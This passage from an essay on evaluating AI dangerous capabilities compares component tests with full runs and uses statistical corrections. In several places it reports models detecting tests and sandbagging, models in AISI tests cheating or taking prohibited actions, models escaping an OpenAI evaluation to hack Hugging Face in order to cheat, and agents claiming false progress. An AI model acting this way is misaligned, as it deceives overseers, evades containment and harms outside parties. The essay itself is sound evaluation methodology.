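Models may also hold back. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a misaligned system could recognise a test of a dangerous skill and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Suspecting a test could also have the opposite effect, since a model that would refuse to attack a real company might go ahead if it believes the network is fake.

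Precautions can make a test less realistic. AISI used to give agents internet access during some cyber evaluations because an attacker would have it, but it tightened its controls after agents acted against real people. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce military systems or advanced laboratories, and that testers should not try to after recent containment failures. Some of the lack of realism is therefore deliberate and likely to last.

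Other features of full runs make success too easy. The 32-step network, for example, had no defenders. Zero Energy was better protected, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that it had no security team either, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The model's cyber safeguards were also off, so the result overestimates what the public could do with the released model, though it may be about right for an attacker who has bypassed the safeguards.

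Organisers of biology trials often supply equipment and materials, or replace a dangerous step with a simpler one. CSIS points out that an AI model may help design an experiment without providing the materials to carry it out. If getting the materials is the hardest step for a novice, a trial that includes them will overstate how often novices would succeed by themselves.

Some apparent successes shouldn't count. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in a set of AISI cyber tests used shortcuts, workarounds or actions that the rules prohibited. On a task with one intended solution, evaluators can compare what the model did with that solution. This is harder in an open-ended full run, where unexpected routes are part of what the evaluator wants to find. Someone has to read the record of the run to tell whether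 the model exploited a weakness that a real network could have, which should count as a success, or one in the scoring software, which should not.

These errors pass straight into any correction. Let T be the true success rate, s the fraction of it that full runs detect, and C the component-based prediction. The full runs will show a rate of sT on average, so an evaluator who corrects by multiplying will use the factor sT/C, and

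corrected prediction = C × (sT/C) = sT

If s is 0.5, the corrected prediction is half the true rate, T. More runs give a more precise estimate of sT, but they don't bring it closer to T. If the evaluator applies the same factor to another model, that prediction contains the error too. When the effects of absent defenders or supplied materials dominate, s is above 1 and the corrected prediction is too high.

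How much a string of failures shows also depends on s. Fifty-nine failures rule out values of sT above 5%, and so values of T above 5%/s. If s is 0.5, the true rate could still be as high as 10%. If s is 0.07, roughly the ratio between the first two GPT-4 Turbo results, it could be as high as about 70%. An evaluator can't determine s from full runs alone. They have to vary the tools, budget or defences and see how much the result changes, and even then they can account only for the differences somebody thought to vary.

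### Real incidents

An incident outside a test avoids some of these problems because the target and its defences are real. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS reports that the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gained higher privileges and moved between systems, and that they did this to get information to help them cheat on the evaluation. Booz Allen treats the episode as proof that a model has completed an entire attack in the real world.

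The incident is good evidence that such an attack is possible. Before July, someone could have argued that models only succeed on undefended practice networks, and that argument is now much weaker. But an incident is a full run without a count of attempts, so it doesn't give a success rate. One break-in is a rate of 10% if ten comparable runs had the opportunity, and 0.01% if ten thousand did. Failed attempts rarely make the news, and the number of successes is also uncertain because the public learns only about the attacks that somebody discovers and discloses.

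The conditions of an incident are also hard to reconstruct. The Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI's own infrastructure, with models that were already working on hacking tasks. A criminal group would have a different starting point and different goals. Booz Allen also mentions an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 and describes as conducted almost entirely by AI. When people step in at critical points, they are partly responsible for the success, and the incident can't show how they would have done without the model, which is the comparison that matters for uplift.

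Developers could make incidents more useful as evidence by publishing how many runs had similar access and instructions. Readers could then roughly estimate how often such incidents happen, although the runs would still differ in ways that nobody controlled.

### What a flawed full run can still find

A defender of full runs can accept all of this and reply that full runs can also find a step that the component battery left out. This takes far fewer runs than measuring a rate does, and the result doesn't need to be unbiased.

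Suppose the grandmother's measures ruin half of all cookbooks. The probability that at least one of ten full runs exposes the problem is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. If they ruin only one book in ten, the probability is still 65%. The evaluator has to look at the ruined book and work out what went wrong, but doesn't need to know whether the true success rate is 20% or 40%. Weak tools or a tight budget might lower the success rate without hiding the problem.

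Full runs can also reveal abilities that nobody had listed. Constantin reports that on Zero Energy the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. The head start and the missing security team make the 12 out of 12 result harder to interpret, but the models still showed this behaviour.

The reply only works for steps that the full run includes. If setting off an alarm has no consequences in the full run, no number of runs will show that the battery should have tested whether the model can avoid detection. And if the organisers of a laboratory trial provide all the materials, no participant will fail because they couldn't buy them.

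## The case for combining them, and the arithmetic of a correction

Evaluators who combine component tests with a few full runs want to use the full runs to find missing steps, and also to adjust the predictions for every scenario, including the ones they never run in full.

### A slow check on fast tests

Luca Righetti helped run the eight-week laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues report, and he drew on that experience in the proposal METR published in February 2026. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release, so they can't wait for a trial of each model.

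Benchmarks fit that schedule, but their scores have become harder to interpret. While models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, companies could use the scores to help rule out serious risk. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and nobody knew how far that would help a novice at the bench. Righetti's twice-yearly trials would check what the scores mean. (The proposal covers only models whose safeguards the developer can still tighten after release.)

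Trials also cost less than one might expect. Righetti compares this one's $1.9 million cost with that of two leading biology benchmarks, VCT at an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at $2.9 million. Models beat most benchmarks within months, so Righetti thinks the yearly costs are even closer. But SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the cost of developing a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, against millions for a well-powered uplift study, and says benchmarks typically last a few model generations.

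Righetti thinks a shortage of people who can organise trials is a bigger obstacle than money. Most of the costs are also fixed, so once the participants are in place, it is easy to give them another AI model to use.

The proposal doesn't include a formula for turning a trial's result into a correction. Statisticians have one, which they developed for other problems.

### Prediction-powered inference

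Suppose an evaluator has a list of N scenarios, such as different simulated networks, and a component-based prediction for each. Write f(X_j) for the predicted success rate in scenario X_j. The evaluator picks n of the scenarios at random and runs them in full, and Y_i is the success rate in the i-th of these. The estimate of the average success rate over the whole list is

estimate = (λ/N) Σ f(X_j) + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − λ f(X_i))

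where the first sum covers all N scenarios and the second covers only the n that the evaluator ran.

When λ = 1, the first term is the average prediction, and the second is the average difference between the full runs and the predictions for the same scenarios. This second term is the correction, which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) calls the rectifier. That paper addresses sciences where machine-learning predictions are plentiful and measurements are scarce. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the method's formula for an average is identical to an estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976.

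This estimate is right on average, however bad the predictions are. A random sample of scenarios has, on average, the same mean prediction as the whole list, so the predictions in the two terms cancel and leave the mean of Y. For example, if the battery overestimates every scenario by 20 percentage points, the second term subtracts 20 points.

The parameter λ sets how much weight the predictions get. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) added it because bad predictions can make the estimate less precise than full runs alone. With λ = 0, the estimate is the average of the full runs. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so the choice affects only the precision (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*).

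When N is much larger than n, almost all the uncertainty comes from the second term. The variance of the estimate is then approximately

[Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, f) + λ² Var(f)] / n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), which is the slope of the line that best predicts full-run results from component-based predictions. Putting that value back in gives

(1 − ρ²) Var(Y) / n

where ρ is the correlation between Y and f. Full runs alone would give Var(Y)/n. If ρ is 0.8, the variance falls to 36% of that, so each full run is worth about 2.8 runs without predictions. If ρ is 0.5, each is worth about 1.3. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into a rule of thumb for planning: predictions reduce the number of expensive measurements needed by about ρ².

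The gain is smaller if the predictions cover only a modest sample of a larger population. In a simulation in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026), combining 500 measured cases with 1,000 that had only predictions gave as precise an estimate as about 1,100 measured cases alone, when predictions and measurements had a correlation of 0.9. With unlimited predictions, the formula would give the equivalent of about 2,600 measured cases.

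### Good predictions can be wrong

The formula contains the correlation but not the average error, so badly biased predictions can still be useful. On the ten harmless tasks that Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues estimated both ways, the milestone estimates were on average 14 percentage points lower than the rate at which the agent got the right final answer. But the correlation between the two across the tasks works out at 0.91. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.14, against 0.33 for the success rates themselves. With predictions like these, running one task in full would give an evaluator about as much information as running six without predictions.

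Their other method, expert best-of-N, was 55 points too low on average. A correction would remove that error too, but the method's correlation with the success rates was only 0.21. Each full run would therefore be worth about 1.05 full runs without the expert's predictions, so the expert's work would add almost nothing. Ten tasks are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, and Højmark and colleagues picked tasks that should suit milestones, so the milestone correlation of 0.91 is probably optimistic for a real pathway.

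They also ran each task 100 times, which removed most of the luck from the measured rates. An evaluator who runs each scenario only once gets a yes or a no, and no prediction can foresee that perfectly. Suppose the battery somehow gave the exact success probability of every scenario, and these probabilities had a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Then

ρ² = 0.2² / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.19

and each run would be worth only about 1.2, even though the predictions were perfect. Running every chosen scenario ten times would raise ρ from 0.44 to 0.84, but it would also take ten times as many runs. Predictions save the most when scenarios differ a lot, so that the model nearly always succeeds in some and nearly always fails in others.

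### Forty scenarios, eight of them run in full

Here is an invented example. An evaluator has 40 scenarios with an average component-based prediction of 0.30. They choose eight at random and make five full runs of each. The average prediction for these eight is 0.32, and 6 of the 40 runs succeed, a rate of 0.15. With λ = 1,

estimate = 0.30 + (0.15 − 0.32) = 0.13

This is a little below the observed 0.15 because the eight scenarios looked slightly easier than the rest.

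Now suppose the differences between the observed and predicted rates have a standard deviation of 0.35. The standard error is 0.35/√8 = 0.124. With only eight scenarios, a 95% interval extends about 2.36 standard errors each way (the usual 1.96 is for large samples), so it runs from −0.16 to 0.42.

If the evaluator cares only about these 40 scenarios, the interval is somewhat narrower, because they have already run a fifth of them. Mozer's correction multiplies the variance by 1 − n/N, here 0.8, which gives an interval of −0.13 to 0.39. That is slightly too narrow, since five runs don't measure a scenario's success rate exactly.

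Success rates can't be negative, so the evaluator has learned only that the average is probably below about 0.4. The original prediction of 0.30 is well inside that interval, so the eight scenarios suggest, but don't establish, that the battery overestimates the model.

The predictions haven't added any precision here, either. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.35, and six successes spread over eight groups of five can't give success rates with a larger one. So an evaluator who ignored the battery and averaged the eight rates would get an interval at least as narrow.

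A smaller λ would help if the evaluator knew which value to use. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimate it from the data and describe the resulting intervals as always improving on those from measurements alone, but that guarantee is for large samples. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for small samples of normally distributed data, estimating λ helps only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.41 for n = 8. Using the same runs to estimate both λ and the average also introduces a bias and tends to make the interval too narrow. Splitting the runs into halves avoids both problems, but then the correlation has to be above 0.71. With eight scenarios, it seems better to fix λ beforehand, perhaps from an earlier round of tests.

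The evaluator would have to run 23 of the 40 scenarios to get an interval of about ±0.10. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.14 instead, as on the ten milestone tasks, eight would be enough. So it may be worth paying for a better battery before more full runs.

The arithmetic suits simulated networks better than Righetti's trials. A trial with 153 people covers only one scenario, however precisely it measures the result. Two trials a year would cover two scenarios, enough to notice a large error in the benchmark-based prediction for those two projects, but not to estimate an average correction for all the ways someone might misuse biology.

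### How reliability engineers combine tests

Engineers who assess munitions or nuclear weapons have a similar problem, because they can test components far more often than whole systems. Many of them use Bayesian statistics, which start from a probability distribution for an unknown quantity and update it as data come in. Botts (2024), in *Bayesian Statistics*, describes a simple procedure for a system that works only if every component does:

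1. Use the component tests to get a distribution for each component's success rate.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution and multiply them. Repeat this thousands of times to get a distribution for the success rate of the whole system.
3. For each of these system rates, simulate the full tests. Keep the rate only if the simulated number of successes matches the real one.

The rates that remain reflect both kinds of evidence.

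Suppose the cookbook system passes 8 out of 10 component tests on each of the four steps. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the procedure gives a distribution for the whole project's success rate with an average of about 32%. This is lower than the 41% from multiplying four scores of 0.8 because ten tests per step are too few to rule out lower rates. The distribution is about as informative as 19 full runs. If the evaluator then makes ten full runs and one succeeds, the estimate falls to about 24%.

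*Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (Wilson, Graves and colleagues, 2006) gives an example of a system with three components, all of which have to work. It combines 10 tests of the whole system with 20 tests of each component. Every test recorded the time until failure. The resulting distribution for the system's reliability was narrower than the distribution for any single component. The 60 component tests improved the estimate, but by less than 20 more system tests would have.

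A full run can also provide evidence about individual steps. If it succeeds, every necessary step must have succeeded. Botts notes that if it fails and nobody knows why, the engineer can't simply update the components one by one. Wilson and colleagues describe a calculation for cases in between that accounts for which components are known to have worked, which are known to have failed and which are under suspicion. AI evaluators usually have the full record of a run, so they should often be able to use this calculation. For example, if a cookbook run fails at the translation, it counts as a success for the transcription and a failure for the translation, and it provides no evidence about the layout.

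Starting assumptions that are neutral about each step can be very pessimistic about a long pathway. If an evaluator treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, each step has an expected success rate of one half. For a pathway of 32 steps, like AISI's simulated corporate network, the expected success rate before any testing is then about one in four billion. To start with a neutral view of the whole pathway, the evaluator would need to expect each step to succeed about 98% of the time.

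A more serious problem is that the procedure assumes the composition rule is correct. Suppose the evaluator runs 100 component tests on each step of the cookbook instead of 10, and the system passes 80 on each. The estimate before any full runs is about 40%, and the procedure gives that estimate as much weight as about 150 full runs. One success in ten full runs lowers it only to 38%. If the steps interfere with one another, multiplying their success rates gives the wrong answer, and extra component tests make that error harder to correct. Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem because its correction comes only from the full runs.

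### Additive and log-odds corrections

Wilson and colleagues solve the problem by treating the composition rule's error as one more unknown. If q is the product of the component success rates, they write the system's success rate as

p = q / [q + (1 − q) e^(−β)]

The formula multiplies the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) by e^β, which is the same as adding β to the log odds. The composition rule is right if β is zero and overestimates the probability of success if β is negative. Full tests provide evidence about both β and the components.

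In the invented example, the eight scenarios had an average prediction of 0.32 and a success rate of 0.15. An additive correction subtracts 0.17 from each prediction. A log-odds correction that turns 0.32 into 0.15 adds a β of about −0.98 to each prediction's log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 0.375. The table compares these two corrections with a third, which multiplies each prediction by 0.15/0.32, or about 0.47.

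| Component-based prediction | Additive correction | Log-odds correction | Simple multiplication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | −0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | −0.07 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.42 |

Near the average prediction, the choice of correction hardly matters. For unlikely scenarios, the additive correction gives impossible negative success rates, while the other two corrections nearly agree. For likely scenarios, simple multiplication gives a much lower rate than the others. That lower rate would be right if the battery had left out a step that succeeds 47% of the time, since the missing step would roughly halve the success rate of even the likeliest scenarios. An evaluator can find out whether this is the case only by running scenarios with high predictions as well as low ones.

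The additive correction is still the safer choice for estimating the average over the list, because with random sampling it is unbiased whatever the shape of the error. The log-odds correction isn't guaranteed to be unbiased, and if every full run fails, β goes to minus infinity unless the evaluator starts with a prior distribution that limits it.

Evaluators can use both. Chen and colleagues explain that the prediction-powered estimate stays unbiased if evaluators replace the predictions with any fixed function of them. An evaluator could therefore adjust each prediction using β from an earlier round, then apply the additive correction to the remaining error. The individual predictions would be more sensible, and the estimated average would still be unbiased.

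Uncertainty about β greatly affects how evaluators should spend a budget. Wilson and colleagues consider a system of two components that fail independently. If the multiplication rule is certain to hold, and testing the system costs at least as much as testing each component once, the whole budget should go to component tests. They then allow for the possibility that the rule is wrong. In their example, a system test costs 30 times as much as a component test, and engineers have already run two system tests and 15 component tests, with one failure in total. With money for 2,500 more component tests, the best plan they found was to run 83 system tests and only 10 component tests.

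Component tests can't reduce the uncertainty about β, whose 90% interval at the start ran from −1.56 to 2.75. Even if endless component tests showed that q was exactly 0.9, the system's success rate could still be anywhere from 65% to 99%. Wilson and colleagues expect a more even split between component tests and full runs if the engineers already know more about β. In AI evaluation, the composition rule is usually a guess, so the first full runs are probably worth much more than the same money spent on more component tests. This advantage shrinks as full runs accumulate.

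### Choosing which scenarios to run

It is tempting to save full runs for the scenarios where the battery predicts the most danger. Suppose that 10 of the 40 scenarios have an average prediction of 0.60 and the other 30 have an average of 0.20. The battery is right about the 30, but the model really succeeds in only 30% of runs in the alarming ten, so the true average is 0.225. An evaluator who runs only the alarming scenarios finds that the battery overestimates them by 0.30. Subtracting this from the overall average of 0.30 gives a success rate of zero. (Someone who ignored the battery and averaged the full runs would make the opposite mistake and report 0.30.)

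Errors of this kind are likely even if the battery is unbiased overall. Some scenarios have the highest predictions partly because the model was lucky in their component tests, so full runs of them will tend to show lower success rates than predicted. Nobody runs the scenarios with low predictions, though the model might succeed in them by a route the battery doesn't cover.

The evaluator can run the alarming scenarios more often, as long as every scenario has a known chance of selection and the evaluator divides each error by that chance before adding up the errors. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses this method to correct automatic labels of online comments, and explains that it keeps the estimated total unbiased whatever the predictions are, even if someone chose them to mislead.

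In the example, the evaluator might draw six of the ten alarming scenarios and two of the other 30, so each alarming scenario has a 0.6 chance of being drawn and each of the others has a 1/15 chance. The corrected estimate is still right on average, at 0.225. But each of the two ordinary scenarios drawn represents 15 scenarios. If the model succeeded every time in one of them, against a prediction of 0.20, that one result would raise the estimate by 0.30. A more balanced split is safer. One rule in the software of Martinon and colleagues gives each group a share of the runs in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its predictions. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for the alarming scenarios and 0.1 for the others, the alarming scenarios get about three of the eight runs and the others get about five.

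Weights can't help with scenarios that have no chance of selection, such as biological projects too dangerous to run even in part or networks too expensive to imitate. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which gives more weight to measured cases that resemble the unmeasured ones. For example, if half the listed scenarios have active defenders but only a tenth of the full runs do, those few runs can count for more. This doesn't work if none of the full runs has defenders.

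Selection is worst when it depends on the result itself. For example, evaluators might discard runs in which the software crashed, even though crashes are more common when the model is performing poorly. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that such selection biases every method tested, including the plain average of the measured cases. Evaluators can reduce the risk by drawing the scenarios at random before the first run and reporting what happened to each one.

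### Other ways for a correction to fail

The correction applies to one population of scenarios and one model with a given set of tools. If the evaluators later add harder networks to the list of scenarios, the old full runs no longer represent that list.

Song and colleagues also warn against using the same data to build the predictions and to correct them. If an evaluator tried several composition rules, kept the one that best matched the full runs, and then used those same runs to estimate the rule's error, the estimate would be too low and the interval too narrow. The evaluator therefore has to choose the composition rule before seeing the full runs.

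Estimating uplift requires separate corrections for people with and without AI. For the cookbook, the predicted rates were 41% with AI and 24% without, an uplift of 17 points. Suppose the rates in full runs turn out to be 21% and 20%, so the real uplift is 1 point. If the evaluator pools everyone and subtracts the same average error from both predictions, the estimated uplift is still 17 points, because the correction cancels in the subtraction. Mozer shows that the remaining bias equals the difference between the two groups' average errors, and that more data doesn't reduce it. Each group needs its own full runs, which roughly doubles the number of runs.

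Small samples are also a problem because the usual formula for an interval assumes that averages are approximately normally distributed. Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 measured cases to rely on this assumption, or 50 in each group if the evaluator has divided the scenarios into groups. With fewer, they use a bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on many random resamples of the data.

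Neither approach is reliable when every full run fails. Suppose the evaluator runs each of the eight scenarios once, the model fails every time, and the eight predictions have a standard deviation of 0.10. The differences then vary only as much as the predictions do. The corrected estimate is −0.02, and the formula for the interval gives an upper limit of about 6%. But eight failures in a row are quite possible at much higher success rates, and on their own they rule out only rates above 31%. The bootstrap has the same problem, because resampling eight failures produces only failures. The evaluator should instead report the 31%, or use a Bayesian model and state how much of the answer comes from the component tests.

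## What a mismatch reveals

An evaluator can correct predictions without knowing why they were wrong. But they need to know the cause to fix the component tests, or to guess whether the same error will occur in scenarios unlike the ones they ran.

The best-documented examples come from ordinary or defensive tasks: fixing flaws in open-source software, analysing videos of flies, completing hospital paperwork, running small AI research projects and solving artificial security exercises. None of these is a dangerous pathway, and the gaps between predictions and full runs may be a different size on one that is. The methods for tracing a gap to its cause should transfer better.

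### Which way each cause pushes

If the evaluator multiplies component scores to predict full-run success, most errors have a characteristic direction.

| Possible cause | Full runs compared with the prediction | Example from the cookbook project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing step | Worse | No test covers the old kitchen measures |
| Integration cost | Worse | The translation inherits misread quantities |
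| Alternative routes | Better | The system translates straight from the photographs |
| Recovery from errors | Better | An absurd ingredient list sends the system back to reread the handwriting |
| Skills or failures that go together | Better | The same difficult boxes fail several steps, and the rest pass everything |
| Faulty scoring | Either | A lenient marker passes translations that no cook could use |
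| Weak elicitation | Either | The budget covers any single step but runs out during the whole project |

Faulty scoring can make the prediction too high or too low relative to the observed success rate, because it can affect the component tests or the full runs. Suppose a lenient marker passes 80% of the system's work on each of four steps, when only 70% is good enough to use. The prediction is 41%, but full runs succeed only 24% of the time, even if the steps are independent and joining them causes no further failures. A lenient judge of the finished book would instead raise the observed rate. Weak elicitation can also affect either figure, lowering the observed rate if it occurs in the full runs and the prediction if it occurs in the component tests.

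A mismatch over a few runs may also be due to chance. *E-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents make exact changes in software products and get three attempts at each task. The best model, Kimi-K3, succeeded in 74% of attempts. It completed 59% of the tasks all three times and 88% at least once, so its result varied between attempts on 29% of the tasks. Someone who ran one of those tasks only once could easily invent an explanation for either result.

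### Why the total isn't enough

The cookbook battery's prediction can match the full runs because two errors cancel. Suppose the battery predicts 41%, and 41 of 100 full runs succeed. Failures might cluster, which by itself would raise the success rate to 56%, while the battery might also leave out converting kitchen measures, which the system manages 73% of the time. Together, these give 0.56 × 0.73 ≈ 0.41. If somebody then gave the system a conversion table, full runs would succeed 56% of the time, but the battery would still predict 41%.

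A visible mismatch is just as ambiguous. A full-run rate of about 27% could occur because the model does somewhat worse on each of the last three steps in a full run than when tested on them separately. Clustering, combined with a step that the prediction left out and that fails half the time, would give nearly the same rate. Another thousand full runs would measure the rate more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

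### Taking the mismatch apart

An evaluator can narrow down the cause as follows:

1. Record milestones in every full run. Count a milestone only if the record contains evidence for it, since an agent may claim progress it hasn't made.
2. For each step, calculate the conditional rate, which is the share of runs that passed it among those that had passed everything before it. Compare this with the isolated rate from the component battery.
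3. Where the two rates differ, supply correct inputs at that point and rerun the rest.
4. If a particular obstacle seems to be responsible, remove only that obstacle and see whether the result changes.
5. Add a component test for whatever was missing, and check the new prediction against fresh full runs.

The comparison in step 2 divides the whole mismatch among the steps. Write a₁ to aₙ for the isolated rates and c₁ to cₙ for the conditional rates. If every success passes every milestone, the chain rule gives

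observed rate / predicted rate = (c₁/a₁) × (c₂/a₂) × … × (cₙ/aₙ)

A step missing from the test battery has an isolated success rate of 1 in this formula, because leaving it out amounts to assuming it always succeeds. Some runs succeed without passing every milestone. Accounting for them requires another factor, the total number of successes divided by the number that passed every milestone. This factor accounted for most of the error on Højmark and colleagues' ten tasks.

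Conditional rates can mislead because they include only the runs that reached the step being measured. Boxes that pass transcription tend to have clear handwriting, and perhaps plainer language. The system might translate 90% of these boxes from a clean copy, compared with 80% of all boxes. If working from its own transcription lowers its success rate by ten percentage points, the conditional and isolated rates will both be 80%, hiding the loss from integration. The evaluator can detect this loss by repeating the isolated translation test on only the boxes that passed transcription.

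### When the battery leaves out the hard part

In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on flaws in open-source software that the developers had already fixed. In the patch-only setting, the agent gets an input that crashes the program and the crash log, and has to write a patch. In the end-to-end setting, it gets only the code and has to find a flaw, produce an input that triggers a crash, and fix the flaw without breaking the project's own tests.

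Claude Opus 4.5 patched 82.3% of 615 flaws when it had the crash, but completed the end-to-end job in only 19.2% of cases. It triggered a crash in 24.9% of cases and stopped that crash with a patch in 21.9%. Once it had a crash, therefore, it could stop it 88% of the time. If the patch also has to pass the project's tests, which is probably the fairer comparison with 82.3%, the figure is 77%. In the formula above,

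0.192/0.823 = (0.249/1) × (0.77/0.823)

The factor is about 0.25 for discovery and about 0.94 for patching. A battery that tested only patching would have left out the step that causes nearly all the loss.

Other models show different patterns. The last column of this table is the share of flaws a model successfully patched, out of those for which it had triggered a crash itself. Shi and colleagues tested the last three models on a larger set of 920 flaws.

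| Model | Patch-only | Triggers a crash | Whole job | Patching after its own crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 24.9% | 19.2% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 18.1% | 10.6% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 58.5% | 30.2% | 20.7% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.6% | 29.6% | 22.6% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 92% |
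| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 97% |

Sonnet 4.5 was much worse at patching when it had found the flaw itself, which looks like integration cost. GPT-5.2-Codex and the three newer models were better at patching when they had found the flaw themselves. One likely reason is that an agent searching for flaws tends to find the easier ones. It may also understand the code better after building the crash itself.

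Alternative routes also affect the measured success rate. Only about 40% of Opus 4.5's successful runs removed the crash that Shi and colleagues had started from, and the rest fixed something else. Shi and colleagues reasonably count those other fixes as successes, since each removed a real flaw. If they had counted only fixes to the intended flaw, they would have reported a success rate of 7.6% instead of 19.2%.

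Some of the gap between the two settings comes from the budget. Each run was limited to $10 and 90 minutes, and more than half of Opus 4.5's end-to-end runs reached the cost limit. Removing that limit raised its end-to-end success rate from 19.2% to 34.1%. For Opus 4.6, removing it raised end-to-end success from 37.9% to 62.6% and patch-only success from 84.1% to 85.8%, which halved the gap from 46 percentage points to 23.

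A poor scaffold had a similarly uneven effect. Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4% on patching with Anthropic's Claude Code and 68.9% with OpenHands, which tends to read whole files and so fills up the model's working memory. On the whole job, switching to OpenHands cut its success rate by about half, from 10.6% to 5.4%. The same budget and tools can therefore provide adequate elicitation for the component tests but weak elicitation for the full runs.

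Luck seems to explain little of this gap. Shi and colleagues report that agents that failed a task once overwhelmingly failed it again without guidance. When a fresh run got a summary of the failed attempt and why it failed, Opus 4.5's overall success rate (without the cost limit) rose from 34.1% to 41.2%.

### Failing before the skill under test

Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 5 of 15 runs of the reuse exercise from *Beyond End-to-End Success*. It obtained the information it had to reuse in only 6 runs, and succeeded in 5 of those. Someone who had tested reuse in isolation and found it nearly perfect could have mistakenly blamed the 9 failures where the model lacked that information on the difficulty of combining steps.

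A result from the study's other exercises is easy to misread in a similar way. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed four of five runs of a short exercise that required it to reuse a secret, but only two of five runs of a longer version. The three failures happened at an extra search in the longer version, so they aren't evidence of forgetting. The two runs that got past the search both reused the secret correctly.

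Milestones show where a run stopped, but not why. After reading the records, the researchers suspected that Gemini 2.5 Flash was misjudging which communication protocol each service used. To test this, they generated 92 new versions of the reuse exercise and ran each one with a message explaining the protocols, with an irrelevant message of the same length, and with no message. In the 87 comparable pairs of runs, the model obtained the information 95.4% of the time with the explanation and 65.5% with the irrelevant message. The results differed in 32 pairs, and in 29 of those only the run with the explanation succeeded.

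The irrelevant message is a useful control because any interruption might change what an agent does. In this study, the agent reached the information in 73% of runs with no message and 65% of runs with the irrelevant one, though the difference may be due to chance.

An intervention also has to come early enough for runs to reach it. The researchers had first tried restoring the information just before the model needed to reuse it. Both runs got that far in only two of the five pairs, and all four of those runs succeeded, so the researchers learned almost nothing about reuse.

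The diagnosis did not apply to a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. In a repeat of the experiment, this model obtained the information in 98.9% of runs with the irrelevant message but only 79.1% with the explanation. It completed the exercise in 36% of the runs in which it had the information, compared with 98% for the older model. Its main difficulty therefore came after it had obtained the information, and the study doesn't establish what that difficulty was.

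### Stages that fail when joined

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on an analysis that turns videos of fruit flies into a statistical result about how they walk. The analysis has seven stages, each of which would take a scientist hours to months to program. The agents attempted each stage by itself and then the whole analysis, three times each. To pass, their work had to be about as good as a scientist's.

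Every agent failed the first stage, tracking the flies' bodies, in every trial. Multiplying the stages' success rates therefore predicts that no agent will complete the analysis. None did, so the component tests were perfectly accurate when judged by the totals.

Both agents that attempted the whole analysis, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, did worse at one stage than when they performed it alone. They could usually locate 21 points on each fly's body when that was their only task. As part of the whole analysis, Claude Code passed this stage in one of three trials and Codex in none. Horstmann and colleagues scored this stage on separate test data, so errors from earlier stages can't explain the drop.

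The agents seem to have put less care into each stage. Claude Code trained its models for less time than when it worked on a single stage, and Codex left out a standard technique for making models more robust. For two of the stages, nearly half of the model files the agents submitted weren't in the format the instructions required, so Horstmann and colleagues couldn't evaluate them. The agents had made no such mistakes on the single-stage tasks.

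Horstmann and colleagues replaced the agents' intermediate results with correct ones at two points to see how much of the final stage's failure came from earlier errors. The table gives the number of trials that passed the final stage and, in brackets, the average score, where 1.0 is a pass.

| Inputs to the final stage | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All from the agent's own earlier work | 0 of 3 (0.47) | 0 of 3 (0.30) |
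| Correct body tracking, the rest its own | 0 of 3 (0.53) | 0 of 3 (0.33) |
| Correct results from every earlier stage | 2 of 3 (0.93) | 1 of 3 (0.83) |
| Final stage as a separate task | 3 of 3 (1.00) | 1 of 3 (0.73) |

Most of the loss at the final stage seems to come from bad inputs, since both agents score close to their results on the separate task when given correct inputs. With only three trials each, the remaining differences could easily be due to chance.

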